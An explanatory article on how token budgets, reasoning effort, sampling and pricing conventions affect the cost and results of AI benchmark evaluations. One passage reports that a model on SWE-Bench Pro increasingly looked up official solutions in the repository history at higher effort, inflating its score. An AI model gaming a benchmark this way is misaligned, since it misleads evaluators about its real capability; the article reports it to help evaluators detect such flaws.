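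In cybersecurity, the token budget also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An evaluator who keeps an old budget for consistency may therefore underestimate progress.

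### Score curves and the slope at the cap

An evaluator doesn't have to repeat a test at every budget to see how the budget affects the score. One run with a high cap is enough, as long as the harness records how many tokens each attempt had used when it first reached its best score. McFadyen and colleagues calculate the score at any smaller budget t as

S(t) = (1 ÷ N) × sum over attempts of [s × 1(k ≤ t)]

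Here N is the number of attempts, s is an attempt's final score (1 or 0 on most benchmarks), and k is the number of tokens the attempt had used when it first reached that score. The term 1(k ≤ t) equals 1 if the attempt reached it within t tokens and 0 otherwise. Plotting S(t) against t gives a cumulative score curve. If the curve is still rising at the cap, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

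To judge whether it is still rising, the researchers calculate the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) ÷ log10(2)

In this formula, y is the score in percentage points and log10(2) is about 0.301, so g is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat a curve as having levelled off if g is below 1.

Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of 100 tasks, with a cap of 10 million tokens. It solves 42 tasks by 5 million tokens and 45 by 10 million. The base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.301, so the slope is 3 ÷ 0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. If the curve keeps rising at this rate, the model would solve about three more tasks with a cap of 20 million.

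The evaluator should then check why the other 55 attempts ended. Perhaps 35 stopped because the model gave up or repeated itself, and 20 reached the cap. Only those 20 can benefit from a higher cap, and extending them by 10 million tokens each would take at most 200 million tokens, compared with a ceiling of 1 billion for the original run. If the purpose is to find out what the model can do, the extension is worth paying for. If it produces no new solutions, the slope falls to zero and the evaluator can stop.

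This test is imprecise when there are few late solutions. Three late solutions are consistent with an expected number anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, which would put the slope between 2 and 29. The threshold of 1 is also very low. On Terminal-Bench, where each model made 430 attempts per condition, two successes in the second half of the budget were enough to exceed it. McFadyen and colleagues found that all six models were still above the threshold at that benchmark's budget cap, but this alone could mean very little. The average gain in the table above is better evidence that the curves were rising.

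The share of attempts that reach the cap without success is an upper limit on how much a higher cap could raise the score. With oracle feedback, this share was 13.2% on Terminal-Bench, 5.0% on FrontierMath, 4.2% on Humanity's Last Exam and 0.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. Under the same rules, removing the cap could have added at most 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, where most failed attempts ended because the model kept submitting the same answer.

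### What a generous budget can cost

On Humanity's Last Exam, AISI's researchers gave each model 10 attempts at each of 100 tasks, with up to 5 million tokens per attempt, for a maximum of 5 billion tokens per model. With the usual limit of 64,000 tokens per attempt, the maximum would be 64 million, about 78 times less.

The price depends on the type of token. In October 2026, Anthropic charged $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5. Storing text in the cache for five minutes cost $5 per million tokens, and reading it back cost 20 cents per million.

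| Type of tokens | 64 million tokens | 5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All output | $1,280 | $100,000 |
| All uncached input | $256 | $20,000 |
| 5% output, 5% stored in the cache, 90% read from it | $92 | $7,150 |

The third row is the most realistic for long attempts, because most of their tokens are conversation history, but the cost still depends heavily on the exact mix. If output made up only 1% of the tokens, as in Claude Fable 5.2's run of the Intelligence Index, and another 2% went into the cache, 5 billion tokens would cost about $2,500. Short attempts are mostly output, so they are closer to the first row. The bill for a generous budget may therefore be much less than 78 times the bill for a smaller one.

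The maximum cost rises in proportion to the model's prices. The mix in the third row would cost about $20,100 at the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A broader test also raises the maximum. The caps in AISI's main experiment add up to 54.8 billion tokens per model across the five benchmarks, which would cost about $78,000 with Opus 5.5 and the same mix.

Actual use is lower, because most attempts end before reaching the cap. On Humanity's Last Exam, only 1.9% of attempts without feedback and 4.2% of those with feedback used up their 5 million tokens. An earlier article, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, gives costs for cybersecurity tests with a cap of 50 million tokens. The average attempt cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. At that average, 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost $10,000 per model. The high cap was useful, since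 the models solved about 8% of the tasks only after passing 10 million tokens.

The cost of each additional success rises quickly. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points, so each gain took twice as many additional tokens as the one before. In the 100-task example, the first extension would cost up to $286 with the mix in the third row, or about $95 for each of the three new solutions. If all 20 attempts had to be extended again, to 40 million tokens, the next three solutions would cost about $190 each.

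AISI and the security company Irregular suggest choosing the budget with the lowest cost per solved task, which is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of tasks solved. This cost is high at very small budgets because the model solves almost nothing. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per solved task suits someone who wants tasks done cheaply. But the model can still solve more tasks beyond that point, each at an above-average cost, so an evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities should set a larger budget.

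### One long attempt or several short ones

The evaluator can also divide the same number of tokens among several attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts using a tenth of the tokens each, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the tokens raised the success rate from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the rate rose from 62.5% to 65.3%, but three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts. Hard mathematics apparently requires a long attempt before adding a second one helps more than extending the first.

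Repeated attempts also have diminishing returns. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times with a budget of 1 million tokens per problem. A single run solved 29% of the problems on average, two runs together solved 35%, and all 32 together solved 46%. The last 16 runs added only 1.5 percentage points. Epoch AI then gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them.

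These figures count the best of several attempts, so they measure what a model can do when someone can recognize a correct answer. They are not comparable with a score from one attempt per task.

### What each effort setting buys

An evaluator also has to choose a reasoning effort setting. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested four proprietary and four open-weight models at several settings. The questions were 30 problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, with ten attempts each, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, with four attempts each. The agent tests were 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench and 44 from SWE-Bench Pro, with one attempt each. The table shows success rates, in percent, for two OpenAI models, the inexpensive GPT-5.6 Luna and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

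| Model and benchmark | None | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, AIME 2026 | 25.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| Luna, GPQA Diamond | 64.0 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| Luna, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| Luna, SWE-Bench Pro (corrected) | 40.9 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 52.3 | 56.8 |
| Sol, AIME 2026 | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Sol, GPQA Diamond | 82.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
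| Sol, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Sol, SWE-Bench Pro (corrected) | 43.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 59.1 |

Both models improved greatly on nearly every benchmark when they went from no reasoning to low effort. Between low and xhigh, Luna gained another 21 points on both AIME and Terminal-Bench, while Sol gained at most six points, partly because it had little left to gain on AIME. An evaluator who tests only at low effort would therefore underestimate Luna much more than Sol.

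Small differences in the agent results mean little. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 14 points either way on SWE-Bench Pro and 6 to 10 points on Terminal-Bench. When Sol went from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before, which could easily be chance. In a separate dataset with four attempts per task, Sun and colleagues found such reversals about as often as chance would predict.

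The extra cost is easier to establish. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every setting, raising the effort from low to xhigh could not improve the score, but it increased the average cost from 27 cents to $1.24. This was partly because attempts grew longer, from about 15 model calls to 28. Across all models and benchmarks, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks solved at every setting.

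Turning reasoning off can raise the cost of a test. In one comparison, Luna needed an average of 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the attempts without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much. Skipping reasoning saved money on reasoning tokens, but rereading a longer conversation added to the cost.

A higher score at higher effort can also come from a flaw in the benchmark. The original SWE-Bench Pro tasks include the project's version history, which sometimes contains the official solution. Sol looked up that solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol's score at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. The table uses this corrected version. Before paying for more effort or a larger budget because scores are rising, evaluators should read some of the late successes to see how the model got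 them.

Sun and colleagues suggest that users start at the lowest effort and retry at the highest only after a failure. On Terminal-Bench, this method gave Sol a success rate of 88.6%, compared with 83.0% when always using xhigh, and cost 17.4% less. This method requires a reliable way to check answers, and it gives the model a second attempt. On DeepSWE, another software benchmark, two tries at xhigh solved 79.9% of tasks at $6.04 per task, while one try at low followed by one at xhigh solved 76.8% at $3.80 per task.

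The whole study cost about $14,071 at the providers' published prices. The final benchmark runs cost $7,474, a little over half of the total. Another $3,858 went to a language model that labelled what the agents did at each step, and about $2,477 went to development. The remaining $263 paid for testing other harnesses and asking models to choose their own effort setting.

Even so, the researchers could not afford to test every task and setting. They limited SWE-Bench Pro to 44 tasks and left out the max setting for all four proprietary models because of its "extremely high price". Their results at max come only from open-weight models and are mixed. Kimi K3 rose from 52.3% at high to 70.5% at max on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, but fell from 80.9% to 73.0% on Terminal-Bench.

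## Cutting the bill without distorting the result

Evaluators who can't afford every task and setting can spend less in several ways. Discounts don't change the score. Running fewer tasks or attempts makes the score less precise, and a tight token limit can make it wrong.

### Caching and batch discounts

Caching shouldn't affect the score, because the model still works from the same text. In the 50-turn task described earlier, it cut the cost of an attempt from $25.60 to $3.65. The saving disappears if the harness changes something near the start of the conversation, such as a timestamp, because the provider can only reuse stored text up to the first difference. The API reports the number of cached tokens, so an evaluator can spot this problem in the pilot.

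With a batch discount, the evaluator pays less to submit many requests at once and have the provider answer them when it has spare capacity, perhaps hours later. A 50% discount would cut the cost of 1,000 questions with 10,000-token traces from $412 to $206 at GPT-6.2 Astra's price. Batching suits questions that need only one reply. An agent needs each reply before it can take its next step, so a 50-turn task could mean 50 long waits. If the harness counts those waits toward a time limit, attempts will fail for reasons unrelated to the model.

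### Reusing published results

Several groups often pay for the same test. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives the example of an AI company, a university group, an auditor and a journalist who test overlapping models on overlapping benchmarks. If each of the four ran PaperBench on the same agent, at about $9,500 a run, they would spend about $38,000 in total, and sharing one run would save them about $28,500.

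To reuse a result, other groups need to know how the first group got it. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a shared file format and a public database for this purpose. Each record lists who ran the test, the model, the provider they accessed it through, the settings and the scoring method. An optional second file holds every prompt, answer and score, along with any tool calls an agent made. Converters translate logs from three common harnesses (HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI) into this format.

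By May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing them would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the extra cost of agents and reasoning models.

Many records lack information that later users need. On average across the 31 source formats, only 23% of results include the token limit, without which nobody can tell whether a reasoning model had room to finish. Users also need to know which harness was used, because it can change the score. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 with one harness and 48.8 with another on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions.

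Full logs can reveal problems with published scores. When Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks, they found that some official scores of zero came from empty answers, while their own runs produced text. On another benchmark, the official run and theirs had used different examples. An evaluator who wants to rely on someone else's log can first rerun a few dozen tasks and check that the results match.

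Epoch AI publishes logs of most of its own tests, with every exchange, score and token count. For FrontierMath, it shows only the ten public problems, because publishing the rest could leak them into training data.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) uses published scores to predict ones that nobody has measured. From a model's scores on five benchmarks, its method predicts the model's other scores with a median error of 3.9 points. When the method used only data from before each release to predict scores for 27 newly released models, the median error was 4.8 points. Leading models often differ by less than that, so the method is better for choosing which benchmarks to run than for replacing them.

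Old results are also a poor substitute for new ones when the system has changed. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied 574 runs of a 519-question test on a data-analysis agent that was still being developed. It tested a method that skipped questions recent versions had nearly always passed or nearly always failed, and filled in the usual result. The method still ran 69% of the questions and had an average error of 1.5 points. A random sample of 67% had an error of only 0.9 points.

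### Fewer tasks or fewer repeats

The next way to save money is to make fewer attempts at each task. Suppose a model has a fixed chance of solving each task, higher for some tasks than others. Its score is uncertain because a different set of tasks might have been easier or harder, and because each attempt is partly luck.

Let B be the variance of these chances across tasks. An attempt at a task with chance p, scored 1 or 0, has a variance of p(1 − p). Let W be the average of that variance over all tasks. Averaging k attempts at a task divides W by k but doesn't affect B, so a task's average has a variance of B + W ÷ k. Averaging over n independently chosen tasks divides everything by n:

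variance of the mean score = (B + W ÷ k) ÷ n

The standard error is the square root of this variance. More tasks reduce both parts of it, while more repeats reduce only the second.

An evaluator with $800 can make 400 attempts at $2 each. Suppose the benchmark has 400 tasks, the model's average chance of solving a task is 50%, B is 0.15 and W is 0.10. The table shows the standard error in percentage points for different ways of spending the money.

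| Tasks | Attempts per task | Error for tasks of this kind | Error for this benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 2 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 4 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 8 | 5.7 | 5.4 |

The third column treats the tasks as a sample from a much larger pool. The last column is for an evaluator who only wants the average over these 400 tasks. There, B is multiplied by (N − n) ÷ (N − 1), where N is the size of the benchmark. This factor falls to zero when the evaluator runs every task, so the only uncertainty left is from chance variation between attempts. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same factor to calculate how far a subset's score may be from the full score.

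If a new task costs the same as a repeat, the new task is always at least as good. A repeat can be better when each new task has a cost of its own, for example because an expert has to write its grading criteria. If that cost is s and an attempt costs c, a second attempt at every task is the better choice when

s > 2 × c × B ÷ W

In the example, this threshold is $6. If each new task costs $12 to prepare, $800 pays for either one attempt at each of 57 tasks, with a standard error of 6.6 points, or two attempts at each of 50 tasks, with a standard error of 6.3 points.

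A pilot with two attempts per task is enough to estimate both variances. W is half the share of tasks on which the two attempts disagree. If m is the mean score, B is m(1 − m) − W. With the numbers above, the attempts would disagree on 20% of tasks.

When two models attempt the same tasks, the precision of the comparison depends on how much the difference between their chances of success varies from task to task. This variance is usually smaller than B because the same tasks tend to be hard for both models. Running both on the same tasks therefore makes the comparison more precise at no extra cost.

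Repeats are also the first thing to cut when their only purpose is to make the average more precise. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. If B and W were as in the example, the standard error when estimating a model's score on similar questions in general would be 3.6 points after one run, 3.0 after four and 2.8 after 16, so the last 12 runs would add little. They would help more in estimating its score on these 198 questions alone, where the standard error would fall from 1.1 points after four runs to 0.6 after 16.

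With very few tasks, a single run is too noisy to be useful. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, found that accuracy on 25 problems fluctuates by about 9 points. Repeated runs are also needed to measure reliability.

### Smaller question sets

Evaluators can make large question sets much smaller. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that researchers cut HELM's computation by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. Their procedure, Flash-HELM, first tests all models with little computation, then uses more on the top candidates. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) estimated MMLU scores from 100 of the benchmark's 14,000 questions, with an error of about 2%.

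Much of this saving is possible because the benchmarks are large. A score from 100 randomly chosen questions has a standard error of at most about 5 percentage points, however large the full set is. Choosing the questions carefully reduces the error further, but it requires results from earlier models. tinyBenchmarks used results from 395 models, according to *MINCE* (2026).

A subset chosen this way may not work for a new model that is much stronger than the ones used to choose it. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. One experiment built and tested the subsets with models of similar ability, while the other built them with the weakest half of the models and tested them on the strongest 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the methods.

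| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Similar models, 200 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| GP-IRT, from tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random subsets | 2.7 | 12.8 | 1.4 | 11.1 |
| Random sample with corrected predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

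The regression was the most accurate method for similar models but did very badly for stronger ones, even with 200 questions. The last method predicts the new model's results on the questions it didn't attempt, then uses its results on the others to correct for prediction errors. It was the only method that, on average, beat a plain random sample for stronger models, but its advantage had almost vanished at 200 questions. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports the same pattern in a similar test.

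Methods that use old results more cautiously are more accurate on newer models. Ling and colleagues run five inexpensive models on a pool of questions, draw many random subsets of the pool, and keep the subset whose average score is closest to the pool's. When they built subsets with older models and tested them on newer ones, the average error was 1.7 points, compared with 2.0 for a random sample and 2.3 for tinyBenchmarks.

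Few studies have directly tested whether subsets chosen using older models rank reasoning models correctly. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used 100-question subsets to rank models from the Qwen3 family, which can write reasoning traces. Subsets chosen using the Qwen3 models themselves reproduced the full ranking exactly on five of six benchmarks. When the subsets were chosen using the older Qwen2.5 family, agreement with the full ranking varied by benchmark. A random sample is therefore safer for a new reasoning model, and every model in the comparison should answer the same questions.

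### Smaller agent benchmarks

Agent benchmarks have less room for savings because many contain only 50 to 300 tasks. Ling and colleagues found that running a random 20% of tasks gave an average error of 3.7 points on ten agent benchmarks, compared with 2.1 on text benchmarks.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* recommends keeping only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. A task that every agent solves, or that none does, can't help rank them. On seven benchmarks, this filter reduced the number of tasks from 1,006 to 373. For the six with cost data, the median cost of testing one agent would fall by $447, from about $720, if the remaining tasks cost as much as the average task. On individual benchmarks, the filter removed 44% to 70% of tasks, which *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes as a 2- to 3.5-fold reduction.

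For agents that joined the leaderboards later, the shorter benchmarks gave nearly the same ranking as the full ones, with an average rank correlation of 0.95 (1 means an identical order). Random subsets of the same size were less reliable. On CORE-Bench Hard, their correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.91 depending on which tasks were sampled, while the filter averaged 0.90.

A high correlation is easier to achieve when the agents range from very weak to very strong, so it doesn't guarantee that the top agents are in the right order. When the new agents used an unfamiliar harness, even the best selection methods put about one in ten pairs of agents in the wrong order. The filter also changes the score, because it removes the easiest and hardest tasks. Evaluators who use the reduced set should report only a ranking or an estimate of the full score with a margin of error.

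The filter needs full results from at least five to ten earlier agents, and preferably about 15. Public logs can supply these results for free. The filter fails on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, because only four of its 65 tasks fall in the middle range. It also stops working after a large jump in ability. If a new model solves nearly all the selected tasks, the evaluator must run the full benchmark to see how much better the model is.

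### Staged budgets

With a staged budget, the evaluator starts by spending a little on each task, then spends more only on those the model hasn't solved. This is safest when the score is the share of tasks solved at least once in several attempts, because the evaluator can stop after the first success on a task without changing the score.

Suppose a model gets up to eight attempts at each of 100 tasks, and each attempt has a 50% chance of success on half the tasks and a 5% chance on the other half. Making all eight attempts at every task takes 800 attempts, while stopping each task at its first success takes about 436. At $2 per attempt, stopping early saves about $730, and the model solves about 67 tasks either way. But the harder tasks then receive most of the attempts, so dividing 67 successes by 436 attempts gives 15%, while the model's true average success rate is 27.5%.

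Retrying failed tasks inflates a score meant to reflect a single attempt. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task would score 75% after one retry. The evaluator should extend only the attempts that reached the budget limit, which requires a harness that can save and resume them. The result should match that of a test run with the larger budget from the start, as long as the harness doesn't show the model how much budget it has left.

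Continuing every unfinished attempt costs about as much as setting the higher limit from the start. To save money, the evaluator can continue a random sample of them. Suppose 40 of 200 attempts reach the limit and continuing each one costs $20. Continuing all 40 would cost $800, while continuing ten would cost $200. If three of the ten succeed, about 12 of the 40 probably would too, which would raise the score by 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.5 points.

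### Token caps and timeouts

Lowering the limit on every attempt and accepting the resulting score is the riskiest way to save money. This penalizes the models that think longest, since unfinished attempts usually count as failures. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that evaluators often copy the limit from a test of non-reasoning models, for which it was large enough.

Doubling the token limit can greatly raise a model's score. In a test described in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a model scored 51.6% with a limit of 256 tokens and 92.0% with a limit of 512. It ran out of tokens on 59.2% of questions at the lower limit and 3.0% at the higher one.

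The effect also differs between models. *Broken Chains* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and DeepSeek solved no competition mathematics problems when limited to 10% of their usual tokens, while xAI's Grok still solved 83%. A ranking at that cap would mostly reflect how well each model performs when interrupted.

To detect the problem, evaluators should count truncated attempts, meaning those cut off by a limit. The API gives the reason each reply ended, and the harness can record its own timeouts. They should count timeouts separately because these also depend on how fast the provider's computers are that day.

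The count also shows whether a comparison between models can be trusted. Suppose two models are each given 200 questions. Model A finishes all 200 and gets 140 right, for a score of 70%. Model B finishes 150, gets 126 of those right and reaches the cap on the other 50. It scores 63%, but with more tokens it could have scored as much as 88%. So the test doesn't show which model is better.

Leaving out the truncated attempts doesn't solve this. Model B would then score 84%, but the questions it finished were probably the easier ones. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), a model answered questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with a cap of 512 tokens. It got 99.0% of the finished answers right but only 31.8% of the truncated ones, some of which contained a usable answer.

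It helps to decide in advance how much truncation is acceptable. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) planned to use a token cap that let at least 90% of reasoning traces finish, but no model met that condition within the paper's maximum of 2,048 tokens. In one comparison, 25.7% of traces reached the cap with one training method and 12.5% with the other. The paper therefore reports the difference in results but doesn't treat it as a fair test of the two methods.

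Even if few attempts hit the token limit, the limit may still have affected the results. If the harness shows a model how many tokens remain, the model may give a hasty answer just before it runs out, and the log will record the attempt as finished. Rerunning a random sample of tasks with a much higher limit would reveal this.

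## Turning tokens into dollars and recording the cost

Two evaluators can run the same test, use the same number of tokens and report very different costs. The run produces only token counts, so the evaluator has to choose which tokens to include and what prices to multiply them by. In early 2025, one such choice raised ARC Prize's cost estimate for an OpenAI model tenfold, although the token counts hadn't changed.

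### Choices behind a dollar figure

Evaluators can report the list price or what they paid. The two differ when a provider gives discounts or free credits, as OpenAI did for some tests in ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The amount paid is useful for planning a budget, but other people may not get the same deal. ARC Prize therefore reports costs at public list prices.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to count savings from caching and batch discounts. Some providers charge more per token for very long requests.

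A single paper may use more than one convention. In OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues price the judge model at OpenAI's list price without caching. For the agents, they use prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many companies' models, and include caching. The difference is reasonable because the judge reads each attempt in a single request, while an agent rereads its history at every step. But adding the two costs together mixes conventions. They also price every request at the rate for the shortest requests, so their figures are too low if any requests were long enough to cost more.

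An open-weight model often has no single list price because several companies host it. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* therefore gives each model's cost at both the lowest and the highest price on OpenRouter in July 2025. Evaluators should also name the host they used, because some hosts run a model at reduced numerical precision, which can affect its score.

Failed calls also affect both the score and the cost per task. When ARC Prize tested o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, which is about 30% of the full set. The cost per task also depends on whether the evaluator divides by 37 or by 100. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard, partly because the tasks that came back seemed to be the easier ones. A request that times out may also use tokens that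 the harness doesn't record, so it helps to check the harness's total against the provider's invoice.

Finally, the evaluator has to decide whether to include retries and grading, and should give the date of the prices, since providers change them.

### One run under three conventions

Suppose an agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra attempts each of 200 tasks once. It reads 500 million input tokens, of which 460 million come from the cache and 40 million are new text that the provider stores there. It writes 12 million output tokens. The list price per million tokens is $8 for ordinary input, $10 for storing text in the cache, $0.40 for reading it back and $40 for output.

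| Convention | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price, ignoring the cache | $4,000 | $480 | $4,480 |
| List price, with caching | $584 | $480 | $1,064 |
| Price paid, with caching and a 50% discount | $292 | $240 | $532 |

The highest figure is more than eight times the lowest. If one group reported $4,480 for this model and another reported $1,064 for a competitor, a reader might think the competitor cost about a quarter as much, even if both models had used the same number of tokens at the same prices.

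None of the three totals includes retries or grading. If restarting crashed attempts cost $56 and a judge model cost $120, the total at list price with caching would be $1,240.

### The changing price of o3

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, and ARC Prize published a preview version's results on ARC-AGI-1 in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The preview scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished tasks with less computation and 87.5% with more. GPT-4o had scored 5%. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it couldn't tell how much the training had helped.

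The model worked through each task six times in the smaller setting and 1,024 times in the larger. Each of these samples averaged about 56,000 tokens in both settings. In total, the smaller setting used 33.5 million tokens and the larger 5.7 billion, or 57 million per task. ARC Prize reports that the larger setting used 172 times as much computation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task according to estimates* quotes the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, who calculated that the larger setting produced about 43 million words per task, nearly as many as the Encyclopaedia Britannica.

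OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize had to use another model's price. At first, ARC Prize published costs only for o3's smaller setting. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded a cost of $6,677 for a run on the benchmark's 400 public tasks. That run used 111 million tokens, so the price was about $60 per million, the same as o1's output price. At this price, the larger setting would cost about $3,400 per task.

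In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, which was ten times higher. Dataconomy reported that ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop considered o1-pro a closer comparison because of the amount of computation o3 had used. Sherwood News reported the resulting increase in *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro. The table applies each price to the token counts for the 100 unpublished tasks.

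| Date | Price per million tokens | Smaller setting, per task | Larger setting, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 (apparently o1) | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 | $600 (o1-pro) | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | $80 (o3-pro) | $27 | $4,560 |

The borrowed price could also have affected whether the model qualified for ARC Prize's public leaderboard, which had a $10,000 cost limit. At $60 per million tokens, the smaller setting cost about $2,000 for the 100 tasks and was within the limit. At o1-pro's price, it would have cost about $20,100.

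The token counts make it possible to check other estimates. The larger setting used 9.5 billion tokens on the public tasks, about 86 times as many as the smaller one, so it would have cost about $570,000 at the same price per token. Willison's rough estimate was $1.15 million because he multiplied the smaller setting's cost of $6,677 by 172. ARC Prize's current table seems to mix prices. It lists $66,772 for the smaller setting on the public tasks, which matches o1-pro's price. At o3-pro's price, the cost would be $8,880.

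No one can confirm these estimates, because OpenAI never sold the preview. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model with less computation available. That model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium on ARC-AGI-1. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scored below 3% and cost $1.22 per task at low effort and $2.52 at medium.

Later models beat the preview's score at a much lower cost. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that the cost had fallen about 390-fold since the preview. The day before, ARC Prize had lowered its estimate for the preview to $4,560 per task, so a 390-fold reduction implies about $11.70 per task for GPT-5.2 Pro. The reduction would be about 2,900-fold if the preview's cost were estimated from o1-pro's price, or about 290-fold if it were estimated from o1's price. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had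 reached 97.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

When a model isn't yet on sale, evaluators still estimate the cost of testing it from another model's price. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* bases its cost estimates for an unreleased model on the price of Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize labels these estimates provisional and promises to retest the model after its release.

### Tokens, computation, time and energy

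Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by measuring cost in another unit, but each has its own drawbacks.

| Unit | What it is good for comparing | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | The expense of using different models and tools | Changes in price, and the provider's own costs |
| Tokens | Runs of the same model | Differences in size and price between models |
| Computing operations | The amount of arithmetic, whatever the price | How efficiently the hardware does it |
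| Elapsed time | How long users wait | How many computers work at once |
| Energy | Electricity use | Hardware, staff and other expenses |

Tokens from different models aren't equivalent. Models split text differently, so the same paragraph may be 1,000 tokens for one model and 1,300 for another. Larger models also generally need more computation for each token. On OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol had similar scores (74.4% and 74.8%) and wrote similar numbers of output tokens per task (about 41,000 and 40,000), but Luna cost $0.51 per task and Sol cost $9.56.

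A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low bill, because some models write much more than others. Nous Research found that open-weight models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed models, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was an exception. On one competition problem about apple trees, it used an average of 268 reasoning tokens, while DeepSeek-R1-0528, also open-weight, used 3,104. The study had only about 20 prompts, so the ratios may not apply to other tasks. A model with a higher price per token can also cost less to use. OpenAI charged 1.4 times as much per token for GPT-5.2 as for GPT-5.1, but found that on several agent tests, reaching a given level of quality cost less with GPT-5.2 because it needed fewer tokens.

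Nous Research also found that some APIs reported unreliable counts of reasoning tokens. For Claude models, the count covered only the version of the trace the customer could see. For some other models, the count was larger than the total output. Nous Research therefore relied mainly on the number of output tokens billed.

Computing operations allow a fairer comparison between models of different sizes. A common approximation is

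operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

where the active parameters are the learned numbers that the model uses to process each token. A model with 40 billion active parameters therefore does about ten times as much arithmetic per token as one with 4 billion. The formula leaves out some of the work of handling long conversations. It also requires knowing the size of the model, which companies usually keep secret for closed models.

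Running time is a poor guide to cost when a provider can process work in parallel. The o3 preview took 1.3 minutes per task in the smaller setting and 13.8 minutes in the larger. The larger setting used about 170 times as many tokens but took only about 11 times as long, presumably because OpenAI generated many samples at once.

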